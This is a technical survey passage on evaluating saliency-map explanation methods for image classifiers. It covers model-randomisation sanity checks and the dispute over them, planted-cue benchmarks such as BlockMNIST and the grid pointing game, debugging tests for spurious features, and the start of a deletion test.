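The dispute about signs predates the main paper. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), reported that random and trained networks produce visually and numerically similar maps. In reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, in *A Note about*. They attributed the similarity to the analysis's use of absolute values and its inclusion of black pixels.

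Integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network computes. In a typical MNIST image almost 80% of the pixels are black. Two maps of the same digit therefore share hundreds of zeros, and in absolute value these all tie for the lowest rank. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps, tied pixels share their average rank and the remaining scores are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image is approximately

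3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were shared zeros. So we can infer little about the trained network from the near-perfect correlation in the workshop paper.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to 0 as the network became random. When they used absolute values and excluded the black pixels, it dropped sharply at the first step and then stayed at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the formula, which multiplies the averaged gradients by the image. When they multiplied the same digits by random numbers, the average correlation between two such products was 0.424. They also drew positive and negative scores in separate colours, and parts of an "8" visibly changed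 colour as more layers became random.

Adebayo and colleagues did a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by two unrelated random vectors and compared the products, which remained similar because the photograph dominated them. A linear model S = w · x shows why. Its plain gradient is w, while for integrated gradients the score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ

where x′ is the baseline. With random weights and a black baseline, the plain gradient is noise, but the integrated gradients are the photograph with noise on it.

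By the time of the main paper, the two sides largely agreed on the facts but drew different conclusions. The paper reports signed correlations next to unsigned ones, and both sides accept that randomisation scrambles the signs but leaves the outline. Sundararajan and Taly recommend drawing the signs and say that researchers need to study how viewers read the result. They state that they have not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned with what an analyst would notice. Many programs draw absolute values, as the section on colouring described, and an unsigned picture of integrated gradients fails their test even though the signed values pass it.

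Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much the multiplication contributes. They computed integrated gradients with and without the factor (x − x′) while randomising an Inception model from the top down. The outline of the object stayed in the maps with the factor, whereas those without it looked random from the third step on and had about half the SSIM with the original map. A test with shuffled MNIST labels showed the same difference. They recommend that users always look at both versions, which is sensible because it takes almost no extra work.

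Kokhlikyan and colleagues then ran the model test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The integrated gradients maps changed as soon as randomisation began, with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the method sums the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and the list has no visible outline that could survive randomisation. They conclude that maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images.

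That conclusion depends on the measure. The experiments used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Rank correlation dropped to nearly zero for both. The numbers under the image maps are as sensitive as those for text, and the difference lies in the outline a viewer can see. The experiments were also small, with one example for the main results and ten for the averages.

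### Whether the choice of task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a good method can fail the model test if the images are too simple. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map of a trained network marks the digit, and the map of a random network may mark it too. The two maps are then alike even though the method works correctly. The same could happen with ImageNet, where most photographs show a single object near the centre.

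In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It affects the trained model, and it also affects which images the researcher uses to compute the maps. To measure the effect of the model alone, one has to consider several tasks for the same image and average over them:

effect of training = Σ P(task | image) × (map of the model trained on the task − map of the random model)

Yona and Greenfeld constructed a second task for MNIST images. They deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to recognise whether something was missing. If both tasks are equally common, an intact digit comes from ordinary digit recognition with probability 2/3 and from the new task with probability 1/3. The guided backpropagation maps of the trained and the random network are nearly the same for ordinary recognition but clearly differ for the new task. The average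 effect over both tasks therefore isn't zero, and guided backpropagation passes the test.

Another experiment used pictures of digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. For the same picture, the first network's guided map marked the digit and the second network's marked the shape.

The last experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, the other from a group that included baboon and payphone, and the label was always the class from the first group. After training, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the example of an espresso next to a baboon, this network's guided map marked only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and a network without the extra training marked both. The plain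 gradient behaved the same way in the two-object and paired-image tasks.

These are good counterexamples to the claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. They also fit Nie and colleagues' observation that trained convolutional layers remove background from guided maps. When the baboon isn't needed for the task, the network learns to filter it out, and it disappears from the guided map.

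But the experiments change only the model, never the class being explained. The paired-image network had learned no label for the baboon, so nobody could request a baboon map and check whether the marked region moved. When Nie and colleagues tested a network that knew all the classes, guided maps stayed almost the same from class to class. Averaging over tasks also doesn't answer the question most users have, which is about their own task. For someone with an ordinary digit classifier, the two maps are nearly the same, and it does not help that they would differ for a classifier of half-digits.

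Yona and Greenfeld show their results only as pictures, with no similarity scores, which is a weakness in a dispute about judging maps by eye. They accept the principle behind the tests but object that the condition may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation can meet it.

### Noise gets a good score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question the use of the similarity scores to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which several of them developed, and guided backpropagation both do badly in the model test, but did better than the gradient methods when the team covered the highlighted regions. The team looked for the cause of this conflict in the model test itself.

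Their first theorem follows from the formula for SSIM. If the covariance of two maps cannot be negative, the score is lowest when the covariance is zero, and then it is at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

which is close to zero unless the maps are flat. Any process that scatters random dots has zero covariance, so a method that ignores the image and the network gets the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation.

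Adding noise to a method's maps makes the method worse but can also improve its score in this test, where a lower SSIM is better. Suppose the maps before and after randomisation have the same mean and variance and a correlation of 0.6, so that their SSIM is about 0.6 if the constants are negligible. Now add independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map. The covariance is unchanged and both variances double, so the SSIM falls to 0.3.

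Mean squared error does not avoid the problem. Binder and colleagues divided each map by the square root of its mean squared score, so that the average squared score is 1. The expected squared difference between two unrelated maps with mean zero is then 1 + 1 = 2. In their experiments, the plain gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2, about what pure noise would score. Binder and colleagues also criticise the original scaling, which divides a map by its largest absolute score. That score depends on a single pixel and varies a lot, so dividing by it adds randomness to the comparison.

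They attribute the good scores of the gradient methods partly to shattered gradients, which resemble noise in deep ReLU networks. The plain gradient does not pass by accident, since it is the exact derivative of each network and changes when the weights change. But the theorem shows that the score cannot distinguish this change from random dots. A low SSIM is therefore not evidence that the plain gradient is a better explanation than a smoother method with a higher SSIM.

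### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after top-down randomisation, because the lower layers keep their trained weights until the last steps. If these layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map must leave that pixel dark. Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to the twelfth layer and randomised the rest five times. The LRP maps of the random versions still marked faces, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and left out skin, grass and the surface of a lake. Most of this pattern was already present in a map of the activity at the twelfth layer.

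A second theorem concerns the pixels that do matter. Take one unit with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Some of its inputs are large, the others are small, and every large input is at least K times as big as any small one. If the large inputs together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no greater than

1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(number of small inputs / number of large inputs)

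For ten inputs of size 10 and ten of size 1, K is 10 and γ is 1, so the probability is 3%. With ninety small inputs instead of ten, γ is 3 and the probability is 9%. The features with the strongest activity therefore usually still dominate after randomisation, and a method that reports contributions will still mark them. The proof covers only a single unit. Binder and colleagues checked its premise by measuring the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 images, and again found low probabilities. They cite the VGG-16 maps as evidence that the effect extends to whole networks.

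Networks with skip connections have a further reason to stay the same. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their previous values, because most of the signal went around the random layer. The network can then be written approximately as

f(x) = A(x; random weights) + B(x)

and the part of the map that belongs to B should not change. This is a serious problem for tests that randomise one layer at a time. It matters less for cascading randomisation, which starts with the output layer and so destroys the logits in the first step.

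These arguments justify some similarity, but not a map that hardly changes. The upper layers determine which active features count for a class and which count against it. When their weights are random, a faithful map may stay on the same bird, but it should distribute the importance over the bird differently. When all 17 blocks of Inception v3 are random, no trained layer is left to account for the resemblance. Some of it may still come from the architecture, since even random convolutions respond to edges, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge. A map that reflects the architecture provides information about convolutional networks in general, but not about what this particular network has learned.

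Binder and colleagues add that nobody deploys a half-random network, so it is unclear which practical property the test measures. But the test uses the random network only as a comparison. If a working classifier and one that guesses produce the same map, the map cannot help a user tell them apart. Binder and colleagues accept this, and recommend the test for checking whether randomisation affects the maps at all, but not for choosing between two methods whose maps are both affected.

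### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct these faults with two new versions of the test. To deal with noise, the smooth version averages each network's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained network's map with the randomised network's. They also randomised the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers could preserve the original pattern.

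The experiment covered seven methods on ImageNet. As the noise theorem predicts, smoothing raised the SSIM of the gradient-based methods, which means they did worse, and it hardly affected guided backpropagation and LRP. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

Hedström and colleagues see this as support for Binder and colleagues. The gap between the methods did shrink, which supports them, but averaging over 50 noisy copies removed only about a tenth of it, and using more copies made little further difference. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the gap, unless smoothing leaves most of the noise in place.

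The efficient version drops the comparison between maps and measures the complexity of each one. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the fraction of pixels in bin i. If ξ is the entropy for the trained network and ξ′ the entropy for a fully random one, the method's score is (ξ′ − ξ)/ξ. The idea is that a random network gives less definite answers, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. For example, a map with its pixels spread evenly over two bins has an entropy of 0.69, and one with four equally full bins has 1.39, so a change from the first to the second scores 1.

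This saves computation by needing only two maps per image. Unrelated noise also no longer guarantees a good score, because if a method's maps are already as disordered as noise for the trained network, their entropy can't rise. But a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If the trained network's map marks the left half of an image and the random network's map marks the right half, the two histograms are identical and the method scores 0, although its map has changed completely. The premise is also doubtful for the networks of Nie and colleagues, whose random weights produced clean guided maps of a cat.

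Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient version to ten methods, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was best on all tasks, and none of the maps from the random networks became as disordered as purely random scores. They conclude that all ten methods do poorly in absolute terms. But they may expect too much disorder, since even a faithful map of a random convolutional network partly follows the edges of the photograph.

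### What passing and failing establish

Failing a test is more informative than passing it, but the failure applies to a combination of method, display, model and images. Before attributing it to the method, a user has to rule out that the colouring removed the signs, that the photograph contained only one thing to mark, and that the randomised network still behaved much like the original. For integrated gradients, the missing signs account for much of the failure, and drawing them is the remedy. None of these causes is enough to explain the failure of guided backpropagation. Its maps of ordinary photographs stayed nearly the same when all the weights were random, and they stay nearly the same when the user asks about a different class, a test that involves no randomisation. They therefore can't explain why a network preferred one class to another. They might still show which objects a network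 has learned to ignore, a more modest use that Yona and Greenfeld's results leave open.

Passing both tests establishes very little. A method could feed the network's weights into a random number generator and draw dots at the positions it produces. Every change to the weights would move all the dots, so the method would pass both tests, but its maps would explain nothing. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", made the same point, welcoming the tests as initial checks but not as an ultimate measure of quality.

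Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from passing a randomisation test than the test supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier designed to show which patches of an image contribute to its decision. The paper tests HiT's maps with cascading randomisation and rank correlation of absolute values, the form of the test that Sundararajan and Taly criticised seven years earlier. The similarity after randomisation was low, and the paper takes this as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The low similarity shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that HiT relies on the marked regions. Testing that requires either a model whose correct map is known in advance or a change to the regions themselves.

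## Experiments in which the correct map is known

Testing whether a saliency map marks the pixels a model relies on requires knowing which pixels those are. For ordinary photographs nobody knows, because the object, its surroundings and camera artefacts may all correlate with the label. Several groups have therefore built datasets or networks in which only certain pixels can determine the answer. They train a model, compute its maps and measure how much of each map falls on those pixels.

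These experiments differ in how much they establish about the correct map. Researchers can shuffle the labels so that a planted mark is the only useful cue, or cut connections in the model so that part of the image cannot affect the output. In weaker designs, they know only that a region matters more to one model than to another.

### Planting a cue in photographs of birds

Even if every photograph of one class has a watermark, a model can ignore it and classify the photographs by what they show. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by first making the rest of the photograph useless for predicting the class. The basic experiment uses two similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern, with 1,000 training photographs of each.

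1. They toss a coin for each photograph to decide whether to keep or flip its label, so the species no longer says anything about the label.
2. They add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph whose new label is positive.
3. They train a ResNet-34, a network of 34 layers, from random weights.
4. If its test accuracy exceeds 95%, they compute its maps and measure the share of the total score that lies in the region where the artefact can appear.

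A model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of 50%. The chance that such a model gets at least 190 of the pair's 200 test photographs right is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so an accurate model must be using the artefact. For a region F and pixel scores sᵢ, the share is

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

If a four-pixel map is (3, −5, 1, 1) and the artefact covers the first two pixels, the artefact's share of the total absolute value is 8/10, or 80%. Random values would give about 50%, because the artefact covers half the map, so Zhou and colleagues always compare the share with the size of the region.

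They trained 100 models with five kinds of artefact: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark. About 70 of the models passed the 95% mark. The methods tested included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which estimates the importance of patches by switching them on and off. No method consistently gave the altered region a share near 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that cover 40% of the image. The maps often marked a watermark when it was present, but did worse when the label depended on its absence.

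Zhou and colleagues also followed the models through training. As accuracy rises, a model must rely more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the map should grow. SHAP was the only method that showed this growth clearly, and it did so only for watermarks.

In a further experiment they kept more of the original labels, so that the birds were informative again. If a fraction r of the labels is unchanged and the model is nearly perfect, the artefact has no single correct share of the credit, but the Shapley value, the averaging rule behind SHAP, gives a lower limit. If r is 0.8, adding the artefact first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5, and adding it after the birds raises accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1, a gain of at least 0.2. The average gain is at least 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, so the artefact should get at least 70% of the credit. In general the limit is 1.5 − r. The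 plain gradient followed this range for images with a watermark, but not for images without one, or for the other artefacts.

A share of 100% is hard for the plain gradient to reach. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of the image and its derivatives are ten times as large as those elsewhere. A viewer would see a bright watermark on a dim background, but its share would be only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. Part of the map may also come from a function common to all the logits, which has no effect on the decision. A low share therefore does not prove that the derivatives are wrong, though it does show that the map is a poor guide to what produced the model's accuracy.

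### Marking places where a cue might have been

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset made from handwritten digits, and uses it to show a specific way in which the gradient misleads. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a 0 or a 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it gives no information about the class. The signal block is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the other half.

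The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the plain gradient marked both blocks, in a fully connected network and in a ResNet-18. Shah and colleagues suspected that it marked the null block because other images have their digit in that position. To test this, they trained networks on a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of these networks marked the digit but not the null block. They call the effect feature leakage, because the map of one image marks places that are informative only in other images. Feature leakage also occurred with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

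Guided backpropagation also shows leakage. Like integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP, it marked both blocks on BlockMNIST and only the digit on BlockMNIST-Top. This does not happen with every dataset. In Yona and Greenfeld's custom tasks, guided maps marked only the object that the network had learned to name.

A tiny version of the problem shows where the leakage comes from. An image has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the others are zero. A simple classifier adds up the first five:

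S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

This classifier is always right, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, whichever number contains the signal. The gradient is correct, since changing any of the five would change the score, but it doesn't show which one contains the signal, which is what the user wants to know. Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on these data. It was flexible enough to have a different gradient for each image, but its gradients also gave all five positions equal weight. They prove that for an infinitely wide network of this kind, at least one classifier with the largest possible safety margin has a gradient that is equally strong at every possible position of the signal. The theorem leaves open whether other such classifiers also have leakage.

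Adversarial training removed the leakage in this small problem and on BlockMNIST. An adversary who can move every number by 0.35 can defeat a classifier that sums the first five numbers, because the five changes together can shift the sum by 1.75. A classifier can resist this by ignoring small values, for example by adding up ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5) over the same five numbers. Its gradient is then 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. This is a possible reason that robust networks have readable gradients, and it doesn't involve the map copying the photograph.

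It is less clear whether leakage is a fault of the map or a property of the network. Shah and colleagues also tested occlusion, which covers a small patch of the image and records how much the output changes. Occlusion marked the null block too. It measures the output directly, so the ordinary network probably does respond to changes in the null block, but too weakly to change its decision. A developer can use that information to judge how the network might react to a new image, but it will mislead someone who asks why this image was classified as a 1.

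### Comparing two models or two images

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, use a weaker guarantee, which lets them work with more natural pictures. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. With ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination, they had 100,000 images. One ResNet-50 learned to name the object and another learned to name the scene. Removing parts of the images confirmed that each network depended on its own part:

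| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object therefore matters much more to the first network than to the second, so a good method should give it a higher average score in the first network's map. Yang and Kim call the difference between the two averages the model contrast score. Among the saliency maps, Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast score. The plain gradient had a low score, and SmoothGrad had a higher one than the plain gradient.

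They then trained a series of scene networks in which a dog appeared in every image of one class, of two classes, and so on up to all ten. The dog was a strong cue when it appeared only in bamboo forests, and removing it lowered the accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in every class, removing it lowered the accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The dog faded from the Grad-CAM maps as it became less useful, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and the dog's edges remained visible throughout. This agrees with the randomisation tests and is more convincing in one respect, because every network here is fully trained and accurate.

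The other two scores compare images. Yang and Kim calculate the input dependence rate with the scene network, which does slightly better without the pasted object. A saliency map should therefore give the object a lower score than the piece of scene it covers, and the rate is the percentage of images for which it does. Choosing a region at random gives about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest rates.

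To measure the input independence rate, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's logits were almost the same with and without it. A method passes on an image if adding the dog changes the average score of the region the dog covers by less than 10%. Most methods failed on over 80% of the images because they scored that region much higher with the dog than without it. Only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient avoided this.

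The input independence rate is weak evidence because a map that never changes would pass on every image. The output can also stay the same even if the network uses the dog's pixels, because their effects may cancel. For example, if S = x₁ − x₂, changing the image from (0, 0) to (1, 1) leaves the score at 0 although both pixels matter, and gradient times input correctly changes from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The input dependence rate does not have the first problem, so it is the better evidence that the plain gradient produces fewer false highlights than guided backpropagation.

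### Grids in which some cells cannot matter

A network can also be built so that a region has no influence at all. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, start from the grid pointing game, an earlier test that joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. For each class present, it measures the share of the positive scores that falls on the correct cell:

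L = positive scores in the correct cell / positive scores in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. The test uses only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell should contain evidence only for its own class. That assumption can fail, for example in a grid with two breeds of dog, where fur in one cell can raise the score of the breed in the other. A map that marks both dogs may then be faithful.

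Rao and colleagues removed the ambiguity by changing the network. In their DiFull setting, the convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each class score uses only the features from one cell. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. A map for the top left cell's score is therefore wrong if it marks the bottom right cell, however similar the two animals look.

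They tested VGG11 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. On ordinary grids, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input all did poorly at the pixel level, with positive scores almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. The same methods were nearly perfect on DiFull.

That near-perfect result is little evidence of the gradient methods' quality. No path connects the other cells to the score, so the derivative there is zero by definition. Guided backpropagation only removes signals during the backward pass, so it can't create one where there is no path. DiFull can identify methods that spread scores across an image, but it can't distinguish a good gradient method from a bad one. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't show whether the marks inside the correct cell are in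 the right place.

DiFull exposes a fault in Grad-CAM, which did well on ordinary grids. Suppose a feature map has an activity of 4 in both dog cells of a four-cell grid, but the score depends on the map only in the top-left cell, where the gradient is 1. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four cells to get a weight of 0.25, so it marks both dogs with 0.25 × 4 = 1. Multiplying each activity by its own gradient correctly gives 4 for the top-left dog and 0 for the other.

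The ordinary grids also gave a more hopeful result for pixel-level maps. Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network above the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input to that layer, both located the correct cell about as well as Grad-CAM. They also blurred the pixel-level maps of integrated gradients, using a wide filter with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a grid 448 pixels wide. On VGG11, the blurred maps located the correct cell better than Grad-CAM. The speckled maps therefore contained correct information about regions, although a viewer could not have read it from the individual dots.

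Blurring did not help gradient times input on ResNet-18, or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which centres the network's signals around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that this centring makes the signs of the contributions almost random, so that they cancel when blurred. Whether blurring improves a map can therefore depend on the architecture.

Recent work still uses these tests. *How to Probe* (2025) uses the grid pointing game to evaluate explanations of ImageNet classifiers, including guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses a related test, which counts a hit when the brightest pixel of a map lies on the object. It found that methods that score whole patches had an unfair advantage, because their maps can have thousands of equally bright pixels and a commonly used program counts a hit if any one of them touches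 the object. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and a patch-based version of SHAP.

When *Playing the network backward* reduced all maps to the same coarse grid, the gaps between the leading methods narrowed, much as they did when Rao and colleagues compared methods at the same layer. The ranking depended on the network: Grad-CAM, a refined version of it, and a form of LRP were among the leaders on ResNet-50, while two forms of LRP led on a vision transformer. These results agree with the older findings that Grad-CAM locates objects well on convolutional networks. They don't show that it is faithful, because the networks could have relied on something other than the object.

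### Faults in the data, the weights and the test images

Developers often look at saliency maps because they suspect a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, deliberately created four faults and examined the maps. Two of the faults were in the training data, one was in the model's weights, and one was in the images the model received after training.

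The first was a misleading background. They placed all birds on skies and all dogs on bamboo forests, and trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only the backgrounds, the network predicted the matching animal for 97% of them, so it had clearly learned to use them. They then used SSIM to compare each method's maps with two versions of the correct map. The first marks the whole background evenly and leaves out the animal. The second weights the background by the same method's map of the background without an animal.

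| Method | SSIM with the even background | SSIM with the weighted background |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad (variance of the maps of noisy copies) | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify the background as the cue, but their results support this less firmly than they appear to. VarGrad ranks near the bottom on one measure and first on the other, so the ranking depends on which map counts as correct. The weighted measure also compares a method with itself, so an edge detector would score well on it because its output for the background is nearly the same with or without the animal.

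Zhou and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the network may also use the animal. They trained a model on the same kind of data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, and both. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows only that the background is enough, so a map that marks part of the dog may be right. They add that a background with a dog-shaped hole still reveals the dog, so a sharp outline around the animal might show that the network uses its contour.

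The second fault was wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the map of each mislabelled image with its map from a network trained on correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps did not reveal which labels were wrong. Some of this similarity may be correct, because the network with flipped labels may have treated many of the mislabelled images much as the one trained on correct labels did. Its training accuracy was 93.2%. If that figure counts the flipped labels as the right answers, and most errors were on those images, the network had learned only about a third of the wrong labels.

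The third fault was resetting some of the network's weights to random values, as a programming error might do. Maps from guided backpropagation and other methods that keep only positive signals did not change when the upper layers were reset, which confirms earlier randomisation tests on another network. The last fault was giving a network images of a kind it had not been trained on. In some cases, its maps looked similar to those from a network trained on such images. A normal-looking map is therefore no evidence that a model is suited to the image it was given.

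### Cues the user suspects and cues nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, the researchers know which feature to look for in the map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when the user doesn't know this. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner.

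They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three spurious cues in a single class: a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. This check is stronger than the one with empty backgrounds because it measures the cue's effect on complete images.

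They used SSIM to compare maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation in three situations:

- To test for a known cue, they compared the spurious network's maps of images containing the cue with a map that marks only the cue.
- To test for an unknown cue, they compared the maps of the spurious and normal networks for images without the cue. If the maps are alike, nothing warns the user.
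- To test for false alarms, they compared the two networks' maps for images that do contain the cue. If these are alike, the normal network also appears to rely on it.

The maps could reveal a cue that was known and visible, such as the tag or the stripes, but were less effective for the blurred background. When the cue was unknown, no method conclusively distinguished the two networks, and none helped participants in an accompanying user study who had not been told about the cue. The methods also marked a cue in networks that did not use it, which is expected of guided backpropagation given its mathematics.

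The test for unknown cues is severe. If an image contains no tag, even a perfect map of the spurious network cannot mark one, so similar maps are not necessarily a fault of the method. The test does establish that looking at more maps of clean images will not reveal the cue. A user's chance of coming across the cue depends on how common it is. If 2% of the images have a tag, someone who looks at 30 random maps has a 55% chance of seeing no tagged image. A user who does see one still has to recognise the highlight as a problem, which is easier for a tag than for a blur.

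Adebayo and colleagues recommend that a user who suspects that a model relies on a visible cue compute maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class associated with it. Because of the false alarms, a highlighted tag is a reason to investigate, for example by adding the tag to other images and checking whether the prediction changes. A user who has already thought of the tag can run that check without a saliency map.

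*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation in this setting. However, evidence that the maps of a spurious and a normal network differ is less useful in practice than it sounds, because a developer with one suspect network usually has no normal version to compare it with.

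### Whether results with planted features carry over

Planted features are simpler than natural ones. A watermark has a fixed shape and a clear border, while the cues a real classifier combines may be weak, overlapping and number in the hundreds. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluation results may not transfer to real situations, and calls for a collection of carefully designed datasets and faulty models.

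Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably also fail harder ones. This is reasonable for guided backpropagation, whose failure to respond to the dog's importance has a known cause that is present in any deep ReLU network. It is less certain for the plain gradient. When a single mark decides the label, the task is easy for the network, but the network's score may saturate and leave the mark dark in the map. BlockMNIST-Top also shows that a small change in the data can turn failure into success. So the plain gradient's poor result on one planted cue can't be converted into an error rate for photographs.

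The other difficulty is that a network may use a cue in a way its designer did not foresee. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could classify an image as negative because the top has no watermark, and a correct map would then mark the empty strip at the top. A test that accepts only the watermark at the bottom would count this map as wrong. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by accepting every region where any of the planted marks can appear. In their design, unlike the one with birds and dogs on different backgrounds, the rest of the image carries no information about the label.

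This repair makes the test fairer but less precise, because a map can score well by marking any pixels within a large region. The test also can't show which pixels inside the region the network used. The planted tests are therefore better at finding false highlights than at confirming that a detailed map is right.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using their procedure to test a saliency method before interpreting a real model with it. The developer trains a similar model that must use a known artefact, then checks whether the method highlights it. For X-rays, the artefact could be a faint tag or a slight blur instead of a bold watermark. If the method misses it, a map of the real model that highlights no such artefacts is not evidence that they play no role.

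## Experiments that remove the highlighted pixels

Planted cues give researchers a correct map, but only for models trained for the purpose. For an ordinary classifier and photograph, researchers can use a cruder check that needs no correct map. They remove the pixels that the saliency map highlights and measure how far the class score falls. If the network relied on those pixels, the score should drop sharply. Many numerical comparisons of saliency methods use some version of this check. But removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the choice of that value can change which method scores best.

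### The deletion test and its area score

The deletion test removes pixels or patches from an image in the order the saliency map ranks them, highest first, and records the network's score for the class, usually its probability, after each removal.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score in a random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

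The usual summary is the area under the curve, with the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each step contributes the mean of the scores before and after it, times the step's width of 1/4:

map's order: (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.30

random order: (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.55

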